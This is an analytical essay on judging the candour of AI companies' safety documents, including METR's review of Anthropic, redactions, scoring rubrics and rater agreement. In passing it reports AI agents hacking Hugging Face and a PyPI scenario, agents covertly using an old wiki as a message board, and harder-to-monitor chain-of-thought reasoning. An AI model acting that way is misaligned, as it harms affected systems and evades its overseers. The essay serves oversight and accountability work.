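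Anthropic also corrected a mistake well in its September account. It identified the earlier claim, explained why it no longer held, and published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis. Readers who find two conflicting statements should check when the company made each one and what evidence it had at the time. Changing a claim after new evidence is a normal part of analysis. It's more worrying when a company gives different accounts to different audiences at the same time, or replaces an account without acknowledging the change.

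The September findings also cast doubt on Anthropic's assurance, when it launched Mythos 5 in June, that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of the PyPI case. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. The June claim may have been a fair summary of those tests, but they had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality.

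Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that OpenAI's initial announcements made the Hugging Face hack look much less serious than METR's investigation showed in August. They campaign against building superhuman AI, so readers should check their claim against METR's investigation. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public, according to Moody (2026) in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*. Comparing OpenAI's published documents would not have revealed the omission, because none of them mentioned the incident yet.

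### Comparing a risk report with a prospectus

Mowshowitz notes that by late October 2026 Anthropic had filed the registration document for a sale of shares to the public. It includes the prospectus, where a company must describe its business and the main risks to investors. Some of those risks overlap with the subjects of the company's safety documents.

Prospectuses and risk reports carry different legal risks. Investors in the United States can sue a company over a materially false statement or omission in its prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. California's AI law gives outsiders no such right to sue over a risk report. The company's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to include every risk they can think of in the prospectus. A danger mentioned only there may reflect their caution, and doesn't show that the company thinks it likely or that the risk report is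 too reassuring.

Statements of fact are easier to compare. Suppose a company states in its risk report that its weapons filter covers all users, but warns in its prospectus that the filter "has not always applied" to some of them. The second statement describes something that happened, so the company can't dismiss it as legal caution. Readers can also look for warnings that something "could" happen when it already has. Investors have sued Alphabet and Facebook over warnings of this kind about users' data, and a federal appeals court allowed both cases to proceed in part.

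Readers can also check whether the two documents draw different conclusions from the same danger. For example, a company might tell investors that stricter safety requirements could delay its products, while telling readers of its safety document that its current safeguards are ample. Both can be true, but readers of the safety document would benefit from knowing what changes the company expects to have to make.

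### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct way to check a public document is to compare it with what the company knows privately. METR had a chance to do this for its two November 2026 publications about Anthropic. One was the review in which METR judged that the risk was low but that the early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. The other was the broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

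Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

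In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

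Anthropic could defend the public wording, because it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader of "not yet" wouldn't have known how close the estimate was to 2, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might already be higher. Secrecy doesn't explain the omission very well, since "about 2, and possibly more" would have given competitors little extra help. Someone with only the public report could not have discovered that its certainty was unjustified.

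Readers need to check that such figures measure the same thing before comparing them. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That doesn't conflict with METR's estimate, because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a model to finish training. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

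The published evidence for METR's estimate is also uncertain. It comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had been improving on this index at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR subjectively estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

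Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a firmer view from Ajeya Cotra of METR. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Cotra read METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. People at the same organisation can therefore read the evidence differently, which is a reason to distrust any document that treats the threshold question as simple.

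### Access and control over publication

A veto lets a company block a review's publication, while a right to redact lets it remove only certain information. A veto is potentially worse for readers, because they may never learn that the review existed, but the outcome depends on how the company uses its rights. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of the misalignment chapter, but it didn't remove anything. In November it had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

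The difference in access probably explains much of this. For the October review, METR saw only the internal risk report, while for the November assessment it saw detailed information about how Anthropic trains its models. A reviewer with more access can reach a better-informed conclusion, but it also has more material that the company won't let it publish. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness.

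Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team wider, "employee-like access". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines this as access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that the team's six members have company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

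Earlier arrangements were much smaller. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and found several that the company hadn't known about. After the Hugging Face hack, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since committed to employee-like access as well, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea.

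Even for the November assessment, METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. According to Brinsa, METR hadn't asked to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. This free access is a much weaker financial tie than the fee an auditor receives from its client.

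METR also depends on Anthropic because its most valuable work requires access that the company can withdraw. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody asks it to soften its findings. It may also come to share the assumptions of the staff it works beside. Readers can't rule out either influence by checking who paid for the work.

Some evidence suggests that METR hasn't been captured. It disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, criticised its wording about the factor of 2 and told readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed. A compliant reviewer could have avoided all of this. But METR has also agreed with Anthropic's overall risk ratings, and outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether a less dependent reviewer would have done the same. A second evaluator with equal access and different funding would be a better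 test. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, which could help if they examine some of the same questions.

Even if reviewers were independent, other researchers would still need to see the evidence to find mistakes in its interpretation. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on "opaque judgment". METR itself wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

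Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the company only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control. They also recommend that the evaluator publish a detailed report at least once a quarter and say whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. These terms would stop a company from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable, if someone other than the company decides what counts as sensitive.

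### What readers can infer from a redaction

A visible redaction is more informative than silence, because readers know that the company withheld something. They have more reason to think the hidden evidence is bad if the company would have published good evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a redacted finding is unfavourable. If the company redacts favourable and unfavourable findings equally often, the redaction is no reason to change that estimate. If it redacts 90% of unfavourable findings but only 45% of favourable ones, a redaction is twice as likely when the finding is unfavourable. The odds that the finding is unfavourable then rise from 1:4 to 1:2, which is a chance of about 33%. That's a reason for more suspicion, but the finding is still more likely to be favourable.

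The company's stated reason for redacting can help readers judge which case they are in. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. This reason is plausible, but it applies more to bad news than to good, because a company that has found a way to speed up its research has more to hide from competitors than one that hasn't. Even redactions made in good faith would therefore tend to remove evidence that research is accelerating, which is the evidence most relevant to the danger.

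Readers can sometimes estimate the effect of the hidden evidence by comparing the reviewer's conclusion with what the published evidence supports. In METR's assessment, the main published estimate was 1.9 and the overall conclusion was about 2, so the redacted evidence doesn't seem to have changed the estimate much. It may still have made METR more confident in it. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. The effect was clearer in October, when METR explained that examples missing from Anthropic's public report had lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring.

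A reviewer's statement about what the redactions affected is more useful than guesswork. For its earlier *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text. Readers can then judge most of the argument from the published evidence. For the November assessment, METR instead provided a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see which conclusions depend on evidence they can't check, and give less weight to METR's agreement on those points if they doubt its independence.

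If a redaction affects an important conclusion, someone other than the company and its chosen reviewer may need to see the original. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then examine the full evidence without publishing details that would help competitors.

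## Scoring rubrics that separate honest uncertainty from marketing

Two careful readers can disagree about how candid a document is. A rubric, which is a fixed list of questions with written scoring levels, lets them compare their judgements point by point. Researchers and nonprofits have built several for AI companies, but most of the scores depend on whether a document covers a topic or a company has adopted a practice, rather than on how candid the document is.

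### What the existing instruments measure

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading companies' frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to guide the graders. Credibility (how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable) and robustness (whether it allows for uncertainty) concern whether the framework would work if the company followed it. Three other criteria concern whether the company will follow it, and the last two concern whether outsiders can check. Each grade has a written description. A C-grade framework, for instance, has "notable areas for improvement" and shows effort "just short of commensurate with the stakes".

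The paper contains only invented sample grades, but Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to grade real companies: a survey of outside researchers, an audit with access to confidential information, or a Delphi study, in which graders discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. Credibility is a judgement of quality, so a framework that merely mentions everything shouldn't do well. But they acknowledge that graders may find it hard to measure many of the criteria objectively or to tell six grades apart.

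Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published their reasons for all 780 scores. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one the company meets to the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

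Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the industry's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company got more than 10% for committing to look for unidentified kinds of risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, got more than 10% for explaining why they had left out particular risks. OpenAI and Meta list the conditions a risk must meet to be included, but don't explain why the excluded risks fail to meet them. These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Most of the researchers work for SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

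The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Every company did badly in "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI.

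| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety Index, overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | 16% | F | D | F |

Meta ranked just above Google DeepMind on frameworks but well below it in the index. Stelling and colleagues attribute a similar gap between their results and earlier rankings to their decision to score only explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios, while Google's relies more on wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

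The index's information-sharing domain is an imperfect measure of candour because its ten indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could do both and still publish a slanted system card. The panel did address slant in one of its main findings, which was that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

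Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies for the Foundation Model Transparency Index on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including risks, training data and environmental impact. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average score in the December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down markedly from the previous year. It also reports that xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest scores the index has recorded. IBM scored 95, according to AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*.

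The fall in the average doesn't by itself show that companies became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.

The STREAM standard is much narrower and covers only how companies report tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point. They cover details such as the number of questions in the test, the safeguards that were active, how human experts did, and what result would prove the company's conclusion wrong. Companies can withhold dangerous details without losing points if they show them to an independent body and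 include its confirmation in the report.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria they compared, eight were fully met by at least one company and another eight were met only partly. None of the three companies met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what would disprove their conclusions. Results also varied by test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's highest count was 5 of 19.

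Missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's maker, SecureBio, later required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked human comparisons. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model beat experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on three more.

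The most recent instrument concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Companies have other AI models read this text for signs of dangerous plans. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, chose five things companies should disclose:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw text and relevant details of the model's design;
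- how readable the text is;
- whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning;
- how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitor;
- how much better a monitor does with the text than without it.

The audit covered disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. All three companies got "full" for the last item and "partial" for the other four.

### How thorough advocacy can score well

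The chain-of-thought audit shows that a disclosure score can reveal little about what a company disclosed. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models. Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon was milder. Yet the two companies have identical marks, so readers can't tell from the table alone which one reported worse news. A "partial" mark can also mean several things, including that a company tested only one kind of task or published the result in a research paper instead of a system card.

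Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that they assess the "presence of commitments, not quality". A company could score well for defining thresholds even if it set them so high that a dangerous model would never reach one, or for promising an outside audit even if it hired an incompetent auditor. McCaslin and colleagues also note that a company can comply fully with STREAM even if its tests and risk assessments are "highly flawed", as long as it gives readers the information they need to see the flaws.

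*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rated 20 reports of AI tests from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly they described details such as who did the testing and what access the testers had. The average score was 0.86. Authors who disclosed that nobody had reviewed their work, and justified this, would get full marks for the item on review. This makes sense for a measure of reporting, but the score would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of reliability.

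A more serious weakness is that STREAM can reward selective disclosure, because graders apply most of its criteria separately to each test a company reports. Suppose a company runs six tests and reports only the four with reassuring results, meeting all 20 applicable criteria for each. Its average score is 100%. If it adds short accounts of the two worrying results, meeting ten criteria for each, its average falls to 83% (100 of 120 criteria), even though it has been more candid.

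Coverage is still worth scoring, because nobody can judge a test without knowing how the company ran it, and graders are more likely to agree on whether a system card gives the number of questions than on whether its argument is fair. McCaslin and colleagues kept subjective judgement to a minimum and had five people try out a near-final version of their criteria on two reports. Some of the criteria also bear directly on candour, such as whether the company says what would disprove its conclusions and whether it describes notable disagreements over what the results mean. Those criteria are a useful starting point for a different kind of rubric.

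### A rubric for candour

The rubric below is a synthesis rather than an established tool, and nobody has tested how consistently readers would apply it. Readers score each claim separately because a company may argue fairly about biological weapons and unfairly about hacking in the same document.

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary evidence | The company gives none | It mentions some without details | It gives enough detail for readers to judge how strong the evidence is | It also explains why the conclusion survives, or changes the conclusion |
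| Rule for choosing evidence | The company doesn't identify the tests it relied on | It identifies them but not why it chose them | It gives a rule, but not when it adopted the rule | It gives a rule adopted before the results and accounts for every test the rule covers |
| Excluded scenarios | The company names none | It says or implies that there are some | It names the main ones but gives reasons for only some, or none | It names the main ones and gives a specific reason for each |
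| Stated confidence | The company uses only words such as "low" or "robust" | It makes a comparison or prediction, but what would disprove it is unclear | It gives a number, range or result that would disprove the claim | It also explains how outsiders could check |
| Caveats in the summary | The summary leaves out the caveat that most weakens the claim | It contains only a general warning | It names the main caveats | It names them next to the claim and gives their size |

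Each level has its own description because readers would otherwise have to decide for themselves what the middle scores mean. Davies and Bearman scored 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 to decide which to recommend, but they defined only the two ends of the scale and acknowledge that the scores in between reflect their own judgement. Four levels should also be easier to tell apart than the seven that Stelling and colleagues used.

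A company that looks for contrary evidence and finds none should get a 3 on that item if it describes a serious search, and a 0 if it only states that it found nothing.

The hypothetical system cards about attacks on a water plant show how the rubric differs from a coverage score. The advocate's card gets 0 for contrary evidence because it leaves out two of the six tests, however well it describes the four reassuring ones. The analyst's card discusses all six and names a result that would change the conclusion, so it gets a 3 for contrary evidence and at least a 2 for stated confidence.

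A skilled advocate could still choose a weak objection and answer it well. To prevent this, readers should give a 3 for contrary evidence only if the company addresses the strongest objection the reader can find, including any from outside critics. The score therefore depends partly on how much the reader knows, which is a drawback. A coverage checklist largely avoids this problem, but only because readers don't have to judge the argument to use it.

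The rubric scores reassuring claims. A plainly unfavourable statement, such as OpenAI's about GPT-6 Astra, is part of the evidence a company has to address when it makes such a claim. Full marks for describing a danger candidly wouldn't mean that the model is safe or that the company had reduced the danger. OpenAI released Astra despite the decline it had reported.

### Two passages from 2026, scored

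Both examples are short passages, scored together with results the companies published elsewhere in the same documents. Further explanation in either document could raise some of the scores.

In the executive summary of its June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 "performs broadly comparably to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview" under prompt-injection attacks.

- **Contrary evidence: 2.** The body of the card includes the browser test, in which Mythos 5 without safeguards did about five times worse than Mythos Preview. Readers can see how strong this evidence is, but the summary doesn't explain how such a gap fits with "broadly comparably".
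- **Rule for choosing evidence: 1.** The summary identifies the tests behind the claim, but gives no reason for citing these and not the browser test.
- **Excluded scenarios: 0.** The claim is about attacks in general, and the passage names no kind of attack that the comparison leaves out.
- **Stated confidence: 1.** Anthropic names the models it is comparing, but "broadly" has no limit. A reader can't tell whether Mythos 5 would have to be twice as vulnerable, or ten times, for the claim to be false.
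- **Caveats in the summary: 0.** The browser result is the one that most weakens the claim, and it isn't there.

Anthropic could reasonably reply that the result hardly mattered because updated safeguards reduced the success rate in the browser test to zero, although it hadn't yet released those safeguards when it published the card. Including that argument in the summary would have raised at least two of these scores. In the same summary, Anthropic acknowledges "some regressions" on self-harm, which would earn a 1 for caveats. A single score for the whole card would hide the difference between how the summary handles these two results.

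The other passage comes from Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which belongs with system cards because it covers a new model's tests and safeguards. As Davies and Bearman quote it, Google found monitoring "more challenging compared to past models" but described the chain of thought as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". The scores apply to the second quotation, which is the reassuring one.

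- **Contrary evidence: 2.** Google concedes that monitoring has become harder, and publishes detailed results on readability and on how well monitors perform. A 3 would require an explanation of why the added difficulty doesn't undermine the reassurance, and the quoted words don't include one.
- **Rule for choosing evidence: 1.** Google identifies its tests, which include trials in a simulated software environment and traps designed to tempt the model. The passage gives no reason for relying on these. Google doesn't systematically report tests of whether the chain of thought reflects the model's real reasoning, although a text can be perfectly readable and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.
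- **Excluded scenarios: 1.** The word "spontaneous" implies that the claim doesn't cover a model that someone has told to disguise its reasoning, but a reader has to work this out. Google did examine the ability separately, and found Argon no better at controlling its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for length.
- **Stated confidence: 1 or 2.** Readers could reasonably disagree about this one.
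- **Caveats in the summary: not scored.** This requires comparing the report's summary with its body, which a quotation can't replace.

A reader could give Google a 2 for stated confidence because "free of" is an absolute claim. A single clear case of the model disguising its reasoning unprompted would disprove it, which makes it much bolder than "broadly comparably". Another reader might give it a 1 because Google hasn't defined "spontaneous". If someone found a disguised passage, Google could attribute it to the wording of the task, and nobody could prove Google wrong.

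The lower score seems better supported. To get a 2, a company has to give the result that would disprove its claim, and here the reader has to supply it. But the dispute arose partly because the description of a 2 leaves unclear whether an implied result counts. Adding "explicitly" would settle this case and probably many others.

### Weights

A total score depends on how much each item counts, and counting them equally is also a choice. Alaga and colleagues gave their seven criteria no weights, though they doubt that all seven matter equally. Stelling and colleagues weighted their four groups of criteria equally, which put Anthropic first with an average of 34% to OpenAI's 33%. Doubling the weight of risk identification and risk analysis, the two groups where OpenAI did better, would put OpenAI ahead by 32% to 31%.

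Readers can do this calculation because Stelling and colleagues published the separate scores. They can't do it for the Future of Life Institute's index, because each expert chose how to weight the evidence within a domain and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. If a company moves from a C to a C+, readers can't tell whether the experts saw better evidence or put more weight on what the company already did well.

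The right weights for scoring candour depend on who will use the scores. Caveats in the summary matter most to the general public, while a regulator's staff will read the whole document and may care more about how the company dealt with contrary evidence. It's better to publish the five scores separately and let people apply their own weights. Anyone who needs a single ranking should at least fix the weights before scoring, so that they can't adjust them to make a favoured company win.

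### When the public text can't settle a question

Some questions about candour can't be answered from the published text. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether "negative findings were softened or withheld". A reader who must give a number will either give the company the benefit of the doubt or assume the worst. A rubric can avoid both by including a separate mark, N, for "cannot be judged from public text".

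N is most important for scoring completeness. A 3 for contrary evidence shows that the company dealt well with the evidence it published, but it may not have published all of it. Readers should therefore score completeness separately, and mark it N until an outside reviewer with access to the company's records confirms that the evidence is complete.

Readers can't rely on noticing when something is missing. Anthropic's public statement that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", would have earned a score of at least 2 for stated confidence, because it gives a number that could turn out to be wrong. Nothing in it would have made a reader suspect that the private version was less reassuring.

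Readers also need a rule for handling N when they combine scores. Suppose a claim scores 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0, for an average of 1.6. If the company withholds enough information to turn the 0 into an N, and readers leave that item out, the average rises to 2, which rewards the company for hiding something. Counting N as 0 would remove that incentive but would punish a company for keeping a real security secret. The fairest solution is to give the total as a range, in this case 8 to 11 out of 15. The width of the range shows how much of the score depends on private evidence.

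A company can narrow the range without publishing the details it withheld. The STREAM standard lets an independent body confirm such details, and an outside reviewer could similarly replace an N with a score. Readers should see who gave that score, because it is only as reliable as the reviewer.

### Why a single total misleads

Two claims can have the same total and very different faults. A claim with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 gets 12 out of 15, and so does one with 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. If the 0 is for caveats in the summary, the first company has written an excellent chapter but a misleading summary, which is all most people will see, while the second has been fairly candid throughout. The Safety Index has the same problem on a larger scale, because Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety. For someone worried about losing control of AI, the D+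 is more useful than the overall grade.

Adding up the scores can also count one fault several times. Anthropic left the browser test out of its summary, which lowered its scores for choosing evidence and for caveats, and helped keep it from a 3 for contrary evidence. A total would also treat every step on the scale as equal, although going from no contrary evidence to a brief mention may matter far more to readers than going from a 2 to a 3.

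Totals for whole documents are worse still, because a company can raise its average with claims that nobody disputes. Suppose a card has one claim that determines whether the model is safe to release and nine minor claims. If the first claim scores 2 out of 15 and the others score 14 each, the card gets 128 out of 150, or 85%. An honest summary can instead list the few claims that the document's main conclusion depends on, with all five scores for each and a sentence explaining the lowest.

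## How reliable such scores are and what they encourage

Scores for candour are useful only if a second careful reader would give similar scores, and if a low score is related to slant. Publishing the scores also changes what they measure, because companies can start writing to score well.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose two readers check the same 100 claims and mark each one "supported" or "unsupported". Each reader marks 70 claims as supported, and they agree on 80 of the 100. But two people who marked 70% of claims as supported at random would often agree too. Both would choose "supported" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and "unsupported" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the readers improved on chance:

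kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. With only 100 claims, the margin of error is about ±0.19, so the true figure could be from about 0.34 to 0.71.

Kappa can be low even when readers agree on almost everything. If two readers each mark 95 of 100 claims as supported and give the same verdict on 92, kappa is only 0.16. The low score is fair because nearly all of that agreement is on easy claims. Each reader finds five unsupported claims, which are the ones that matter, but only one is the same.

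Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, works with any number of readers and allows for missing scores:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

It can also count a small difference between scores as less disagreement than a large one. Suppose one reader gives five claims scores of 3, 2, 1, 0 and 2, and another gives them 3, 1, 1, 0 and 3. They differ on two claims, by one point each. Alpha is 0.51 if every difference counts equally, and 0.85 if disagreement grows with the square of the gap. Anyone who publishes an alpha should say which version they used.

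Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on scores only if alpha is at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. For kappa, many researchers use a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. A kappa of 0.52 is good enough for finding passages to discuss, but not for ranking companies.

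Agreement between readers needs to be reported for each item, because an average would hide differences between items. Readers will probably agree more often on whether a summary contains a caveat than on whether a company answered the strongest objection. In Zhu's silent-revision study, agreement was near-perfect on which changes were material but much lower on which ones the company had announced.

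### Why agreement isn't enough

Scores are reliable if different readers give the same ones, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to. A count of the word "may" is reliable because two readers will get the same number, but they will learn almost nothing about advocacy from it.

Existing scores give some reason to doubt their validity. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models and placed xAI among the leading developers, at about 80%. The Foundation Model Transparency Index for the same year gave xAI 14 out of 100. Both scores may be reliable, since the Atlas gives 45% of its marks for covering safety evaluations and critical risks, while the index covers a wider range of subjects in more detail. But both are presented as measures of transparency, and a reader who saw only one would get a badly incomplete picture of xAI.

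A rubric for advocacy is harder to check, because nobody has a list of documents known to be slanted. The dangers are also hard to measure. Cotra points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may merely have taught models to do well on companies' alignment tests. Researchers can still run smaller tests whose answers they already know.

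A researcher could test the rubric by taking a detailed system card and deleting two unfavourable results from some copies, two unremarkable results from others, and nothing from the rest. Each reader would score one copy. If the rubric detects slant, the copies without the unfavourable results should score lowest. The intact copies show how often readers suspect slant that isn't there. If readers report slant in 60% of the altered copies and 50% of the intact ones, their reports are weak evidence that anything was removed.

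Nobody seems to have published such a test for AI safety documents, but Fiona Godlee and colleagues ran a similar one on reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* in 1998. They inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two weaknesses on average, and 16% mentioned none. At that rate, five readers working separately would together find about three-quarters of the eight (1 − 0.75^5 = 76%), if all were equally easy to spot.

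Some of Godlee's reviewers didn't know who had written the paper. They found about as many weaknesses as the others but were less likely to recommend rejecting it. Hiding the company's name may therefore matter more for an overall grade than for a list of faults. Hiding the name would be difficult with a whole system card, because terms like "Responsible Scaling Policy" identify the company. Researchers could instead attribute the same short passage to Anthropic in half the copies and to xAI in the other half. If the average scores differed by more than chance would explain, the name would be the cause.

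Revised documents offer another way to test the scores. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and dropped several objections after the revision. If the scores are reliable, readers who don't know which version they have should score the March one higher on those points and about the same on everything else.

### Whether scores predict corrections or incidents

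Scores would be more convincing if low-scoring documents later needed more corrections. The changelogs in Anthropic's system cards provide some data. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 card, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. It also withdrew a description of a grading change that it hadn't applied to the published scores. In April, Anthropic removed a quotation from the Mythos Preview card because the quotation came from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6.

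Most of these were accidental errors rather than bias, and the correction to the risk rating made the summary more reassuring. A researcher would need to count only corrections that weaken a safety claim. Even then, a company that never publishes a changelog would have a perfect record.

Incident counts have a similar problem. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is about Anthropic's own August risk report. A company could avoid such an entry by not publishing a report. Counting only problems that outsiders discover would be fairer, though outsiders examine some companies more closely than others.

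There are also too few documents to test whether the scores predict incidents. Suppose companies publish 30 system cards in a year, and serious incidents follow six of the 15 with low scores and three of the 15 with high scores. A gap that large would appear about a third of the time even if the scores were unrelated to incidents.

### Language models as graders

Language models can score far more documents than people can. To build the Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues had a program search the web for information on each topic in their framework. Three language models then labelled what it found "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority decided. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. The largest gap was in tests for deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points.

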